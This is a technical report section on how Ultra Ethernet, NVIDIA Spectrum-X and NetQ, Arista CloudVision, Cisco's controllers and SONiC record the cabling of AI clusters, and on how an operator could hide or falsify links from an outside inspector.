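This addition belongs to a different layer from LLDP, though its name suggests a replacement for it. CP stands for control packet, a packet type that the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification v1.0.2* (2026) defines for its reliable delivery services. Those services run between fabric endpoints, which in practice are the network cards in the servers. The consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) describe the new type as one for features that are either on or off.

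Two cards can share a leaf switch or have three switches between them, and the switches forward control packets like any other traffic. A successful negotiation therefore shows that the cards can reach each other, but not which cables connect them. Version 1.0.3 keeps the LLDP chapter, including both TLVs, and its release notes list no change to that chapter. Broadcom (2026) also describes LLDP as the way to negotiate LLR and CBFC.

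### Encryption between network cards

The transport security layer encrypts data between endpoints and detects changes made in transit. The consortium made it optional, although Pfister's *Ultra Ethernet is ready* describes encryption as standard. The threat model includes an attacker on the path who can insert, delete, copy or alter packets. It treats the switches as untrusted and relies on the part of the network card that handles the keys.

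Encryption protocols such as TLS and IPsec keep separate keys for each connection, which becomes a burden in a large cluster. If all 1,024 ports in the example network communicated with one another, each would need keys for 1,023 others, and there would be 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 pairs in total. Ultra Ethernet gives one group key to all the endpoints in a "secure domain", and the cards derive the keys they need from it. A domain can serve one job or several. Endpoints can join, leave and rejoin it, but the switches between them are not members.

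Suppose a card on leaf-07 sends a packet to a card on leaf-20. The sending card adds an authentication tag, a short value that it calculates from the packet and the key. Leaf-07, one of the 16 spines and leaf-20 forward the packet without having the key, and the receiving card checks the tag. The result would be the same if the packet had crossed a different spine, or a hidden switch that forwarded it unchanged. A valid tag is evidence that a member of the domain produced the packet and that no outsider altered it. It doesn't reveal the route, because the designers wanted the protection to work over any switches and cables.

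The cards do receive a little information about the routes. To spread its traffic, a card puts a number called an entropy value in each packet, typically chosen from at least 256 possibilities, and the switches can use it to select a path. The example network has 64 paths between two cards on different leaves, because a packet can take any of 32 cables up to the spines and then either of two cables down. The replies indicate which entropy values met congestion, so the sending card can avoid them, but they do not identify which spine or cable was busy.

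A switch can also affect traffic without having the key. When congested, it may cut off a packet's data and forward only the header, so that the receiver can quickly request another copy. This also removes the authentication tag, so the specification forbids the receiver from accepting any data from such a packet. It also requires that the packet do no more harm than an attacker could by dropping packets or marking them as congested.

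Membership of a secure domain does not show how the network is cabled either. An operator could give each half of the 1,024-GPU network its own group key, so that cards in one half would reject packets from the other. This would again change only the logical topology, and the operator could undo it by issuing a common key.

All members of a domain share the same group key and, as Pfister notes, have to trust one another. Any member, or an operator with access to the key, could produce a valid tag after the fact, so an inspector who received a recorded packet and the key could not establish which card had sent the packet, or when. The threat model also excludes attacks through the privileged parts of the card and its driver, and an operator with administrator access to the servers can replace the driver.

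### LLDP remains unauthenticated

Transport security does not cover LLDP, whose frames pass between neighboring ports and are not part of the transport protocol. The specification's chapter on link negotiation neither requires nor recommends any other way to authenticate them. Its security advice is to allow only legitimate users to access the interface for reading and changing the settings, for example through NETCONF, a management protocol that runs over an encrypted connection. This leaves the LLDP messages themselves unprotected, as in the LLDP standard, and does not restrict the operator, who is a legitimate user.

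In Ultra Ethernet, a forged LLDP frame can affect performance as well as the map. A device in the middle of the cable could send leaf-07 a frame with spine-01's identifiers but no Options TLV, and leaf-07 would turn LLR off. A forged CBFC TLV that withdrew the request for credits would make leaf-07 send without them, and the spine's buffer could then overflow. Operators therefore have their own reason to want authentication, and equipment makers may give it more weight than an outside inspector's needs.

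The message format has room for a signature. The Options TLV has only 13 spare bits, but the consortium could define a new TLV, since it has used two of the 32 possible subtype numbers and reserved a third. A common type of digital signature takes 64 bytes, and a TLV can hold up to 511. Staying compatible with older devices is harder. If a port accepted unsigned messages from neighbors without the new TLV, as it accepts neighbors without LLR today, a forger could leave the signature out.

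### What the compliance program could add

Ultra Ethernet's compliance program could include an authentication requirement, but the consortium would first have to write one into the specification. The program uses a matrix that lists features as mandatory, conditional or optional for each of three product profiles, and a checklist of tests that each refer to a part of the specification. Signed LLDP messages could be added as a row in both documents.

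Vendors assess their own products for compliance, though they can ask a third party to help with the tests. They then publish a statement of the version, profile and features they tested. The statement covers a model of switch, not the particular switch in an operator's rack. Vendors must also let operators turn off any optional feature that could prevent products from working together, and rejecting unsigned neighbors is such a feature. Even if every switch in a cluster came from a compliant product line, an inspector would still have to check whether the operator had turned authentication on.

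## NVIDIA Spectrum-X: switches, network cards and monitoring from one vendor

Spectrum-X is NVIDIA's line of Ethernet products for AI clusters. If an operator buys the full line, NVIDIA supplies the equipment at both ends of every server cable and the software that collects reports from both. NVIDIA's tools check wiring more thoroughly than a simple comparison of LLDP records, and they would catch most of a technician's mistakes. An operator could still deliberately hide a cable, in several cases by using settings that NVIDIA documents.

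### The products, and two clusters that use them

NVIDIA's current generation combines the Spectrum-6 switch with the ConnectX-9 network card. The switch handles 102.4 Tbit/s, twice as much as its predecessor and enough for 128 ports at 800 Gbit/s. Customers can run either Cumulus Linux or the open-source SONiC on NVIDIA's switches. NVIDIA still lists NetQ as its monitoring software for these networks, and it also sells the cables.

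xAI's Colossus is the best-known example. NVIDIA (2024) announced that the cluster, in Memphis, joined 100,000 GPUs through three layers of Spectrum-X switches, with NVIDIA network cards in the servers. Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, describe networks that OpenAI and Microsoft use to train their largest models. One cluster in the paper has only NVIDIA cards and Spectrum-5 switches, and the team ran a communication test there at a scale of 42,000 GPUs. Another has NVIDIA GPUs and cards but mixes Spectrum-4 switches with switches built on Broadcom chips, so NVIDIA GPUs do not imply an all-NVIDIA network.

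These two clusters have more links per GPU than the example network of 1,024 GPUs. Each card divides its 800 Gbit/s among four or eight ports, and each port leads to a separate set of leaves, called a plane. With eight planes, the example network would have 16,384 links instead of 2,048, and 32,768 link records. Several links can also share one optical module. When a module on a leaf failed briefly during a training run on 50,000 GPUs, it interrupted links to four different servers.

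### How NetQ learns the topology

A small program called the NetQ agent runs on each switch and server that the operator chooses to monitor. NVIDIA's *NetQ Components* lists LLDP among the protocols that the agents cover, along with addresses, routes and the state of each port. A link reaches the operator's map in four steps:

1. Leaf-07 receives an LLDP frame from spine-01 and stores it.
2. The agent on leaf-07 runs a command that lists all the stored neighbors, by default every 120 seconds.
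3. The agent sends the list to a central NetQ server. In version 5.3, this server has to be on the operator's own premises.
4. The server combines the lists and displays each link with a device name and a port at both ends.

LLDP records normally expire after 121 seconds, so the map can show a neighbor for about four minutes after its last message. The agent reports some changes immediately, such as a port losing its signal. It also sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds, and according to NVIDIA's *Validation Tests Reference*, NetQ marks an agent as "rotten" after three missed heartbeats in a row.

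A device without an agent can appear on the map only through its neighbors. If a server sends LLDP messages but has no agent, the leaf's agent can still report the link, but nothing on the server's side confirms it. If neither end has an agent, NetQ receives no record of the link. NetQ can search for Cumulus switches that lack an agent, but only among network addresses that an administrator supplies, with at most 50 in a range. Agent support also varies by version. The NetQ 4.5 guide mentioned agents on SONiC switches, while the NetQ 5.3 guide names only Cumulus Linux.

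According to NVIDIA's *config*, the reference for the agent's settings, an administrator can change the 120-second interval, turn off the LLDP query while leaving the agent running, or replace the query with a different command. That command could be a short script that prints the true list of neighbors with one cable left out. The agent would keep sending heartbeats, and NetQ would show the switch as healthy. The agent can encrypt its connection to the server, but this protects the list only after the script has altered it.

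### Comparing the wiring with a plan

Cumulus Linux includes a program that compares each switch's LLDP neighbors with a wiring plan. NVIDIA's *Prescriptive Topology Manager* recommends putting the same plan on every switch. For four of leaf-07's cables, the plan could look like this ("swp33" means switch port 33):

```
graph G {
    "leaf-07":"swp33" -- "spine-01":"swp13";
    "leaf-07":"swp34" -- "spine-01":"swp14";
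    "leaf-07":"swp35" -- "spine-02":"swp13";
    "leaf-07":"swp36" -- "spine-02":"swp14";
}
```

The program repeats the comparison whenever a link goes up or down. Suppose a technician swaps the plugs in ports 34 and 35 of leaf-07 and leaves port 36 unplugged. The status command would then show, in shortened form:

| Port | Cable status | Expected neighbor | Actual neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| swp33 | pass | spine-01:swp13 | spine-01:swp13 |
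| swp34 | fail | spine-01:swp14 | spine-02:swp13 |
| swp35 | fail | spine-02:swp13 | spine-01:swp14 |
| swp36 | N/A | spine-02:swp14 | (none) |

"N/A" means the port is in the plan but receives no LLDP messages, either because the link is down or the neighbor is not sending any. All three statuses apply only to ports in the plan, so the check would not flag an extra cable that the operator ran from port 50 but left out of the plan.

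Another NVIDIA product, the Cable Validation Tool, also looks for extra cables. NVIDIA describes agents on switches and servers that check every link every ten seconds. They report changes as they occur and otherwise send a full report every ten minutes. The findings include a wrong neighbor, the right neighbor on the wrong port, and a cable that is not in the plan. The tool also flags a port that is up but has no identifiable neighbor, so turning off LLDP would not be enough to hide a cable from it. But NVIDIA lists this last finding as unavailable to users without administrator rights, so an inspector with an ordinary account might never see it.

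### Servers that do not identify themselves

Servers often send no useful LLDP messages, especially when they are new. NVIDIA's Config Manager, which sets up and manages the switches, can still check the servers' links. It queries each switch directly, without needing a NetQ agent, and compares the results with the cabling recorded in the operator's inventory database. The check also works with some switches from Arista, Cisco and Juniper.

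NVIDIA's *Cable Validation* explains that a link must be up and then pass any one of three identity checks. The link passes the first if the switch's LLDP record matches the intended device and port. Failing that, it can pass if the switch has seen traffic on the port from the hardware (MAC) address listed in the inventory for the server's network card. For some newer GPU servers, a description in the LLDP message can also identify the server and the cable.

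The MAC check can place a GPU server on the map even if the server never sends an LLDP message. But it is weaker evidence of a direct cable than LLDP, because traffic keeps the sender's MAC address when it passes through an ordinary switch. A hidden switch between the server and the leaf would not change the result. An administrator can also usually change a card's MAC address.

When a cluster is first installed, the inventory may not yet contain the servers' MAC addresses. Operators can then tag a port so that the check covers only whether the link is up. NVIDIA warns that leaving this tag in place would permanently hide swapped cables. A different tag excludes a port from the check and suppresses any warning about an unexpected neighbor. NVIDIA intends it for custom cabling, but an operator could also use it to hide a cable. Since the report lists only problems, a port with either tag can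 look the same as one that passed. An inspector would have to search the inventory for the tags.

### A map built from test packets

OpenAI and Microsoft also have a source of evidence that does not depend on LLDP. Araujo and colleagues stopped the switches from choosing each packet's path, as they do in most networks. Instead, the sending network card writes the path into the packet as a list of switch identifiers. Clustermapper, a program with an agent on every server, uses these lists to send test packets to a chosen switch and back. Together, the agents test every link every millisecond. If packets return from a leaf but not from a spine beyond it, the fault is between the two.

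Each switch compares the next identifier in the packet with its own. If a technician swapped two cables, a test packet for spine-01 would arrive at spine-02, whose identifier doesn't match, and would probably be lost. The mistake would look like two broken links, regardless of what the switches reported about their neighbors.

Test packets show that traffic can use a path, and the switches handle them in the same hardware as other data, so the results are harder to fake than a database entry. But the operator assigns the identifiers and runs the agents. A hidden switch that forwarded the packets unchanged would not affect the test, and nothing would prompt Clustermapper to test a cable that is missing from the configured paths.

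### What NVIDIA requires of AI cloud providers

NVIDIA is also a customer of cloud companies, from which it rents GPU capacity for its own service, DGX Cloud. NVIDIA (2026) publishes requirements for these providers and updated them most recently on September 1, 2026. Two of them require the provider to answer questions about topology through a programming interface. They appear in NVIDIA's *Network Transport and Fabric Visibility*:

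- NET01: for each server, the interface must identify the switches that connect it to the core of the network, for example its leaf and spine. Each switch needs a unique identifier that does not change.
- NET02: for each server with NVLink, the interface must return the identifier of its NVLink domain, the group of GPUs that NVLink joins directly. In a rack of 72 connected GPUs, all the servers would normally return the same one.

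This information is meant for scheduling software, which can use it to assign jobs so that GPUs that communicate heavily are close together. NVIDIA's Topograph tool supplies such information to schedulers, and NVIDIA's *NetQ Topology Provider* recommends taking it from NetQ in Spectrum-X networks. These requirements are relevant to governance because they already oblige a cloud company to disclose part of its topology to an outsider in machine-readable form.

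The answers would be weak evidence of wiring. NET01 does not require ports or cables to be listed, so complete answers from 128 servers could reveal none of the example network's 2,048 links. NET01 also allows a "switch" to be a logical domain instead of a physical device, so a provider could give all 16 spines a single identifier, and an inspector would not learn how many there were.

Logical domains also don't show whether a separation is physical or only configured. The interface could return domain A for half of the 1,024 GPUs and domain B for the other half whether the operator had built two separate networks or had only configured the switches to block traffic between the halves.

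NVIDIA marks both requirements "INFO", which its *Appendix* defines as a requirement that its public test suite either cannot test or does not currently test. A customer could do some testing of its own by timing messages. On the all-NVIDIA cluster, Araujo and colleagues measured 5.09 microseconds between cards on the same leaf and 6.54 microseconds when messages also crossed a spine. If a provider gave two servers the same leaf identifier but messages between them consistently took the longer time, the customer would have reason to doubt that they shared a leaf. Timing would not reveal an unreported cable that carried none of the customer's traffic.

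### Identity, adjacency, completeness and transferability

All these tools identify devices by names, addresses or port labels, none of which requires a secret key. Config Manager also logs in to a switch and compares its configured name with the inventory. But it generates the switch's configuration from that same inventory, so if the operator entered a false name there, the two would still match.

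The most interesting measurement for adjacency is the optical power on the cable. The Cable Validation Tool raises an alert if the light loses more than 3 decibels, or about half its power, between one end of the cable and the other. A passive splitter that diverted half the light to another device would be close to that limit. A hidden switch would probably not trigger the alert, because it has its own transmitter and could send at the expected power.

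Completeness depends on lists the operator maintains, including those of devices with agents, planned cables and tagged ports. Config Manager also skips switches whose operating system it does not support, such as SONiC. It lists unreachable switches at the top of its report, which helps an inspector spot a gap. A switch missing from the inventory would appear only as an unexpected neighbor of another switch, and the operator could suppress that warning with a tag.

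The reports also do poorly on transferability. NetQ keeps a history, so an inspector could check how the network looked last month. However, NetQ timestamps each entry using the reporting device's clock, and the operator controls both that clock and the database. Config Manager's reports are spreadsheet files, which the operator could edit before handing them over.

### One vendor at both ends of a cable

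Using one vendor has advantages for an inspector. If NVIDIA signed link records, a single trust anchor could cover both ends of all 1,024 server links. The inspector also has fewer formats to interpret, but this advantage is limited because even NVIDIA's own tools have to handle several naming schemes. NVIDIA warns in its documentation that "A56p0", "eth_r0_0" and "C1-2-L1" may all refer to the same connection, and tells operators to check the names before moving any cables.

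However, two reports from NVIDIA equipment are not independent checks on each other. A flaw in NVIDIA's software could produce the same error at both ends, and someone who stole one of its signing keys might be able to forge both records. The assumption that NVIDIA is not colluding with the operator is also weaker, because the operator may be one of its largest customers. Mixed networks like the one with Broadcom chips could reduce this problem if the vendors' reports are independent.

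For now, having one administrator for the servers and switches matters more than having one vendor. The LLDP software and NetQ agents on the servers and Cumulus switches run on Linux systems that the operator controls, so the operator could falsify the reports from both ends of a server link without NVIDIA's help.

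## Arista CloudVision and Cisco Nexus Dashboard: controllers from switch makers

Arista and Cisco, like NVIDIA, sell software that collects reports from switches and uses them to map how the network is wired. Both companies also offer to run such software themselves in the cloud. When they do, the operator no longer holds the only copy of the map and cannot easily rewrite its history. A false report can still enter the map, although Cisco's cloud-run product makes this harder.

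### From an Arista switch to the CloudVision map

Arista's EOS operating system keeps the state of the whole switch in one internal database. According to Arista's white paper on CloudVision, the database includes the configuration, the neighbors and the port counters. When leaf-07 receives an LLDP frame from spine-01, an agent on leaf-07 streams the new neighbor entry to CloudVision with a timestamp from the switch. The agent uses gNMI, an open protocol for reading and changing the state of network devices. CloudVision uses these entries to draw the link and stores both current and earlier values in a central database.

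The agent sends changes without waiting for a query, so the map should lag less than the one in NVIDIA's NetQ, which collects neighbor data every two minutes by default. How current the map is still depends on LLDP's timers.

CloudVision also uses heuristics to classify each device as a leaf, a spine or an endpoint, and its analytics calculate some neighbor relationships. *Topology View*, an older Arista guide, describes "layout hints" that users can enter to adjust the drawing. An inspector should therefore ask for the underlying LLDP entries instead of relying on the drawing.

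The drawing also mixes physical and logical topology. Arista's *CloudVision Topology* lists LLDP links alongside several kinds of tunnel, and two devices at the ends of a tunnel may have other switches between them. CloudVision draws a path between two devices if they share at least one connection, and shows the individual links in a side panel. In the example network of 1,024 GPUs, the main drawing would show the 1,024 cables between leaves and spines as 512 paths. If a technician removed one of the two cables between leaf-07 and spine-01, the drawing would still show the path.

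CloudVision has a slider that lets users view the network at an earlier time. Arista says that CloudVision stores all the data it collects and compresses it without losing detail, but this is not a promise to keep the data for a particular number of years. An inspector who wanted to see last year's wiring would first have to find out how far back that installation's records go.

### Switches from other vendors

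CloudVision can also include switches that do not run EOS. Arista's *CloudVision Sensor Deployment Guide* (2024) describes a virtual machine, the sensor, that the operator installs on its own premises. The sensor uses SNMP, an older management protocol, to collect system information, interfaces and LLDP neighbors from other vendors' devices, then forwards the results to the cloud version of CloudVision. Futuriom's *Arista Load Balances AI, Gets Oracle Onboard* (2025) notes that Arista's software can view third-party networks this way but cannot change their devices.

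| Device | How CloudVision learns of it | What the map can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Arista switch | The agent streams the switch's state | Its ports and neighbors |
| Another vendor's switch, with a sensor | The sensor queries it | Its ports and LLDP neighbors |
| Device that only sends LLDP | Its neighbors report it | One end of each link |
| Device with no LLDP, agent or sensor | It has no direct source | At most, an active port with no named neighbor |

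Suppose the 16 spines in the example network are Arista switches and the 32 leaves come from another vendor. Without a sensor, CloudVision would receive 1,024 link records, all from the spines, and would have no records of the 1,024 server cables. A sensor could add 2,048 records from the leaves, half for links to the spines and half for links to the servers, if the servers send LLDP messages.

The operator can also alter the records at the sensor. During installation, the operator sets the password for the machine's root account, which gives them complete control over the machine. They could then change the sensor's software so that it leaves a cable out of the list it forwards to Arista.

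Exporting the data can remove more information. NetBox is a widely used inventory database for networks, and NetBox Labs has a tool that copies CloudVision's inventory into it. The tool gives third-party devices a placeholder instead of a hardware model, and it labels a device as an Arista switch only if the device reports an EOS version. The label is useful for stocktaking, but it depends on what the device reports about itself.

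### Servers, network cards and training jobs

Arista has extended its monitoring to the server end of the cables with its "AI Agent", configuration and monitoring software for AI clusters based on EOS. According to Intelligent Data Centres, the agent can run on NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, or on the server itself. The switch can then configure the card and help diagnose its faults. According to APMdigest, the agent also streams measurements from the cards or servers to Arista's central data store.

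If the agent reported each card's LLDP neighbor, CloudVision could compare the two ends of all 1,024 server links. If the agent ran on the card, someone who controlled only the server's operating system would also find it harder to alter the reports, but the operator normally administers the card too.

A CloudVision dashboard also links each training job to the servers and switches it uses, according to Techstrong TV's *Arista CloudVision 360° Observability for AI* (2026), a recording of an Arista presentation. The dashboard gets some of this information from the software that assigns jobs to servers.

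CloudVision's job records could expose a cable that is missing from the map. If the operator claims that the 1,024 GPUs form two separate clusters, but the dashboard lists one job on servers in both, the inspector would have good reason to look for a connection between them. The operator could avoid this suspicion by registering the work as two jobs that exchange data, or by changing the job records before CloudVision receives them.

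An inspector would also have to search for such discrepancies specifically. Arista's *AI Networking* cites about 15,000 network events a day at one customer's large AI deployment. CloudVision filters these to show the ones that need an operator's attention. A brief change of neighbor on one port may matter much more to an inspector than to an operator trying to keep a training job running.

### Nexus Dashboard, on the operator's premises

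Cisco uses Nexus Dashboard for its own AI clusters. Cisco (2025) describes one with 256 NVIDIA H100 GPUs and another with 512 H200s, both connected by Cisco switches. Nexus Dashboard runs on management servers in the same data center and reaches the backend switches through their management ports. It configures the switches and displays the topology, but the white paper does not explain how Nexus Dashboard identifies the links or how long it keeps the link records. Cisco's switches commonly learn their neighbors through LLDP or CDP, Cisco's older equivalent.

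Neither cluster contains another vendor's switch, so they also do not show how Nexus Dashboard handles one. If Nexus Dashboard did not manage such a switch, it could at best get information about it from a neighboring Cisco device.

An inspector who trusted the parts list for the smaller cluster could use it to check that the link records are complete. The list has 12 backend switches with 64 ports each, or 768 ports, and 768 optical modules for them. Of the 512 cables, 256 connect GPUs to switches and use one switch port each, while the other 256 connect switches to each other and use two. The cables fill every port, so each port should have a link record. The operator could still unplug a listed cable and use its ports for something else, but it would then have to falsify the records for those ports.

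Traffic measurements would be a poor substitute for such records. Cisco's jobs were small enough that their GPU traffic stayed within the leaf switches. A map based only on this traffic would have missed all 256 cables between the leaf and spine switches, half of the backend network.

Nexus Dashboard can manage the frontend, storage and management networks as well as the backend, according to Cisco's 2026 reference design. It can also import job information from Slurm, which schedules work on clusters. However, the operator chooses which networks to add and controls the servers that hold the results.

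### How a switch joins an ACI fabric

ACI (Application Centric Infrastructure) is an older Cisco design in which a central controller manages the whole fabric. Cisco's current reference design for AI clusters uses Nexus Dashboard or Hyperfabric instead, but ACI is a good example of a controller that combines LLDP with a device certificate, a signed statement of the device's identity.

Suppose an operator connects a new switch, leaf-07, to spine-01, which already belongs to the fabric. Cisco's troubleshooting guide and its security recommendations describe this sequence:

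1. The two switches exchange LLDP messages. Leaf-07 announces its serial number and learns the number of the virtual network that the fabric uses for its own management. It accepts the first such number it receives.
2. Leaf-07 requests an address from the controller over that virtual network. An administrator approves the switch, which receives an ID in the fabric.
3. Leaf-07 and the controller open an encrypted connection, for which the switch uses a certificate that Cisco installed at the factory.
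4. Leaf-07 downloads its configuration and enters service.

A setting determines whether the fabric checks the certificate. According to Cisco's hardening guide, permissive mode encrypts the connection but doesn't validate the certificate or enforce the serial number. Strict mode validates the certificate and compares its serial number with the device's own. Cisco made strict mode the default for new fabrics in release 6.1(1) of the controller software, but upgrading doesn't change an existing fabric's setting. Cisco (2022) also warned of a software fault that could make a switch appear as active without a valid certificate. An inspector should therefore check the mode and the certificate separately from the switch's status.

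The certificate's subject field, which identifies its holder, contains a product number and a serial number (N9K-C93180YC-EX and FDO20432LH1 in Cisco's example). The field lists no switch ports, such as port 33 of leaf-07 or port 13 of spine-01, so the certificate does not bind the switch to its place in the wiring. The example is valid from November 2016 to November 2026, and a technician could move the switch many times in that period without invalidating the certificate.

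The controller has two pieces of evidence. The certificate check shows that a device with the right key is reachable over the management network. The LLDP record shows that a message containing a particular serial number arrived on port 13 of spine-01. The two serial numbers may match, but only the one in the certificate is signed. A hidden switch could forward both the LLDP messages and the encrypted connection between leaf-07 and spine-01, and both checks would still succeed.

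The certificate check has also had weaknesses. Cisco (2019) disclosed that its ACI switches did not validate certificates strictly enough. An attacker could authenticate with any certificate that Cisco's manufacturing authority trusted, given the matching private key. Seils, in a post on Cisco's community site, describes keys in secure storage on each device, so extracting one from a switch may be difficult. But the keys were 1,024 bits long, which is too short by current standards.

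ACI's Mis-Cabling Protocol could also reveal some hidden connections. Switches send small test packets, marked with the fabric's key, out of their ports. If a packet returns, there is a loop. For example, an unlisted switch that joined a port on leaf-07 to one on leaf-20 might pass a test packet between them. But the protocol is off by default at the fabric level, and the unlisted switch could discard the test packets while forwarding everything else.

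### Hyperfabric, run by Cisco

Cisco runs the controller for Nexus Hyperfabric in its own cloud. Customers can use Hyperfabric with their own servers or buy a version that includes the servers and GPUs. According to slides from Cisco (2025), a single design covers the whole cluster in that version, and monitoring extends from the switches to the servers' network cards.

Cisco's *Nexus Hyperfabric Security White Paper* (2025) describes stronger checks than ACI's. When a technician connects a new switch, the neighboring switch finds it through LLDP and checks the certificate in the new switch's security chip. The cloud checks that certificate again, along with a fingerprint of the software. The new switch can join the fabric only after an administrator has added it to the fabric's design in the cloud.

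The neighbor's check comes closer than ACI's to establishing that the two switches are adjacent, because the neighbor can identify the port on which it found the new switch. But the white paper describes no signed statement that includes both ports, so a hidden switch between them that relayed the check unchanged might go undetected.

Hyperfabric also makes it much harder for the operator to alter reports at their source. Its switches run only software that Cisco has signed and will not start if someone has modified it. Their local console offers diagnostics and cloud connection settings but cannot configure the fabric. By contrast, an administrator can replace NetQ's neighbor query with a script, and Arista advertises "unrestricted programmability" of EOS to customers who write their own software.

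Unused ports on Hyperfabric switches listen for another switch but do not forward data, so a cable between two unused ports would not immediately create a secret connection. This helps with the problem of idle ports, but only on Hyperfabric switches. An operator could still configure a port for a server and plug in another vendor's switch, or connect the servers through other network cards that Hyperfabric does not manage.

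The connection to the cloud also has a weak point. Some companies use a proxy, a machine between their network and the internet, to decrypt outgoing traffic and check it for data leaks. Hyperfabric switches detect such a proxy and add a second layer of encryption, but they remove that layer if an administrator accepts the proxy's certificate. The proxy could then read the LLDP reports and perhaps alter them. Cisco stores the proxy's certificate chain, so an inspector could ask Cisco whether a customer had used a proxy.

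### What a vendor-held copy adds

If Arista or Cisco runs the controller, the operator can still send new reports but should not be able to change old ones without the vendor's help, as it could if the database were on its own servers. The vendor can also record when each report arrived, which would be useful with CloudVision because the switches supply the times and the operator controls their clocks.

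The vendor could also help check that the map is complete by comparing its serial numbers with those of the switches it sold to the operator. A switch missing from the map might be a spare, and the operator might have bought others secondhand, but the comparison would give an inspector specific equipment to ask about.

Hyperfabric already has a read-only role that could let an inspector view the map on Cisco's servers without receiving files from the operator. A user with more rights could also create a read-only token, which lets the inspector's software retrieve the data for up to 24 months. However, Cisco divides its service into separate "organizations", which can represent different parts of a company. An operator could put half of a cluster in an organization that the inspector cannot access. The inspector would need Cisco to confirm that the list of organizations was complete.

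A gap in the reports would also need an explanation. Hyperfabric switches keep forwarding traffic if the cloud service fails, and an operator could cut the management connection on purpose. Cisco's copy would then show when the reports stopped, but not what technicians did with the cables during the gap.

Operators would have reasonable objections. A map shows how many accelerators a company has and how it has arranged them, and job records could show what it is training. Cisco says it separates customers' data and restricts its employees' access, but a break-in at a vendor could expose many clusters at once. Because the service also configures the switches, an intruder might even be able to disrupt them. Some operators would also object to storing the map abroad. Arista's 2024 guide lists cloud regions in only six countries: the United States, Japan, Germany, Australia, Canada and the United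 Kingdom.

Vendor-held copies may also be least common for the largest clusters, where regulators would most want them. Arista says the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Facebook, typically build their own automation instead of buying a complete product. A rule that relied on Arista's cloud could therefore cover many medium-sized clusters but miss some of the largest.

As a partial solution, the operator could keep the map and send an outside party only a cryptographic hash of it each day. The operator would hash the map together with a secret random number so that nobody could test guesses about the map. At an inspection, the operator would reveal the map and the number, and the inspector could check that neither had changed since the hash was sent. This would expose later edits without disclosing the wiring in advance, but it would not show that the original map was true.

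### The controllers against the four tests

Neither vendor's documentation describes signatures on exported topology data. ACI can require the customer's software to sign its requests, but the controller does not sign its responses. An encrypted connection to the controller does not let the recipient prove to a third party that the data came from it.

| Controller | Identity | Adjacency | Completeness | Transferability |
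|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arista CloudVision | No documented hardware signature on link records | Relies mainly on LLDP, which a hidden switch can relay | Depends on which devices the operator connects | No documented signature on exports; Arista can hold a copy |
| Cisco Nexus Dashboard | No certificate check described for Cisco's own AI clusters | Method of deriving links not described | Can cover all of a cluster's networks, if the operator adds them | No documented signature on exports; the operator holds the data |
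| Cisco Hyperfabric | Checks each switch's certificate and software | The neighbor checks the certificate, but no signed record of both ports is described | Unused ports listen for other switches, but the operator can leave out equipment | No documented signature on exports; Cisco holds a copy |
| Cisco ACI | Checks the certificate and serial number in strict mode | Relies on LLDP; the certificate names no port | Can detect some loops through unlisted equipment | Signed requests, but no documented signature on exports; the operator holds the data |

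## SONiC and Broadcom chips: open switch software without a fixed controller

SONiC (Software for Open Networking in the Cloud) is a free, open-source operating system for switches. Arista and Cisco sell controllers for their switches, but SONiC comes without one, so each operator decides which program, if any, collects the link records from all the switches. Anyone can read the code that writes those records, and an operator can change it.

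### Who develops SONiC and who uses it

Microsoft developed SONiC with the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, to run the network of its Azure cloud. They published the code in 2016, according to GSI's *SONiC Overview* (2026), a guide from a German physics laboratory. The Linux Foundation took over the project in 2022. *Software for Open Networking in the Cloud Moves to the Linux Foundation* (Lovato, 2022) presented the move as a way to give SONiC neutral governance. A governing board now approves two releases a year. The project's leading members include Microsoft and Alibaba, which run SONiC in their own data centers, and Arista, Cisco and NVIDIA, which sell their own switch operating systems.

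Microsoft is still the most prominent user. *SRv6 uSID for Hyperscalers SDN use cases* (Lu, 2025) reports that more than 90 percent of the switches in the lowest layer of Microsoft's network ran SONiC by April 2025. *How SONiC Powers the World's Largest AI Infrastructure* (Lu and Mahajan, 2026) describes SONiC's use in Microsoft's Fairwater AI data center. The network there has only two layers of switches but can grow to about 524,000 GPUs, because each switch connects to 512 neighbors and each network card connects to eight separate planes. If every GPU has one card and the network is non-blocking, the full design would have about 4.2 million links to GPUs and as many between switches. At two records per link, that makes about 16.8 million link records, compared with 4,096 in the example network of 1,024 GPUs.

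GSI also lists Alibaba, with more than 100,000 SONiC devices, and an 800-GPU cluster in Japan. Meta is an exception among the large operators because it runs its own open-source switch operating system, FBOSS.

### Containers around a shared database

SONiC is based on Debian Linux. Each function, such as routing or LLDP, runs in its own container, which isolates a program and its files from the rest of the system. The containers share results by writing to and reading from a Redis data store, rather than communicating directly. Cisco's *SONiC Architecture* describes five main databases within Redis.

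| Database | What it contains |
|---|---|
| CONFIG_DB | The operator's settings, including the neighbors it expects |
| APPL_DB | What the programs have found, such as LLDP neighbors and routes |
| STATE_DB | The current state of ports and other parts of the system |
| ASIC_DB | Instructions for the switch chip |
| COUNTERS_DB | Traffic totals for each port |

A process called syncd passes the instructions in ASIC_DB to the chip through the Switch Abstraction Interface (SAI), a common set of commands for switch chips. Each chip maker supplies a library that translates these commands for its own hardware. The same operating system can therefore run on more than 100 switch models, with chips from Broadcom, Cisco, Marvell, NVIDIA and others.

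### From an LLDP frame to a database entry

On the cable between port 33 of leaf-07 and port 13 of spine-01, the spine's announcement passes through the leaf in four steps:

1. The chip recognizes the frame's destination address and hands the frame to the switch's processor, along with the number of the port where it arrived.
2. A program called lldpd reads the frame and stores the neighbor's details.
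3. A second program, lldp_syncd, copies them into a table in APPL_DB called LLDP_ENTRY_TABLE.
4. When an outside program asks for the neighbors, another process on the switch reads this table and sends the answer.

An administrator can also display the neighbors on the switch itself. In the format that Cisco's *Link Layer Discovery Protocol* shows for SONiC, with simplified port names, the entry on leaf-07 could look like this:

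```
Interface:    Ethernet33, via: LLDP, RID: 2, Time: 0 day, 01:34:39
  Chassis:
    ChassisID:    mac 0c:c4:7a:00:00:01
    SysName:      spine-01
  Port:
    PortID:       ifalias Ethernet13
    TTL:          121
```

Only "Ethernet33" and the age of the entry come from leaf-07's own observation. The rest came from the frame.

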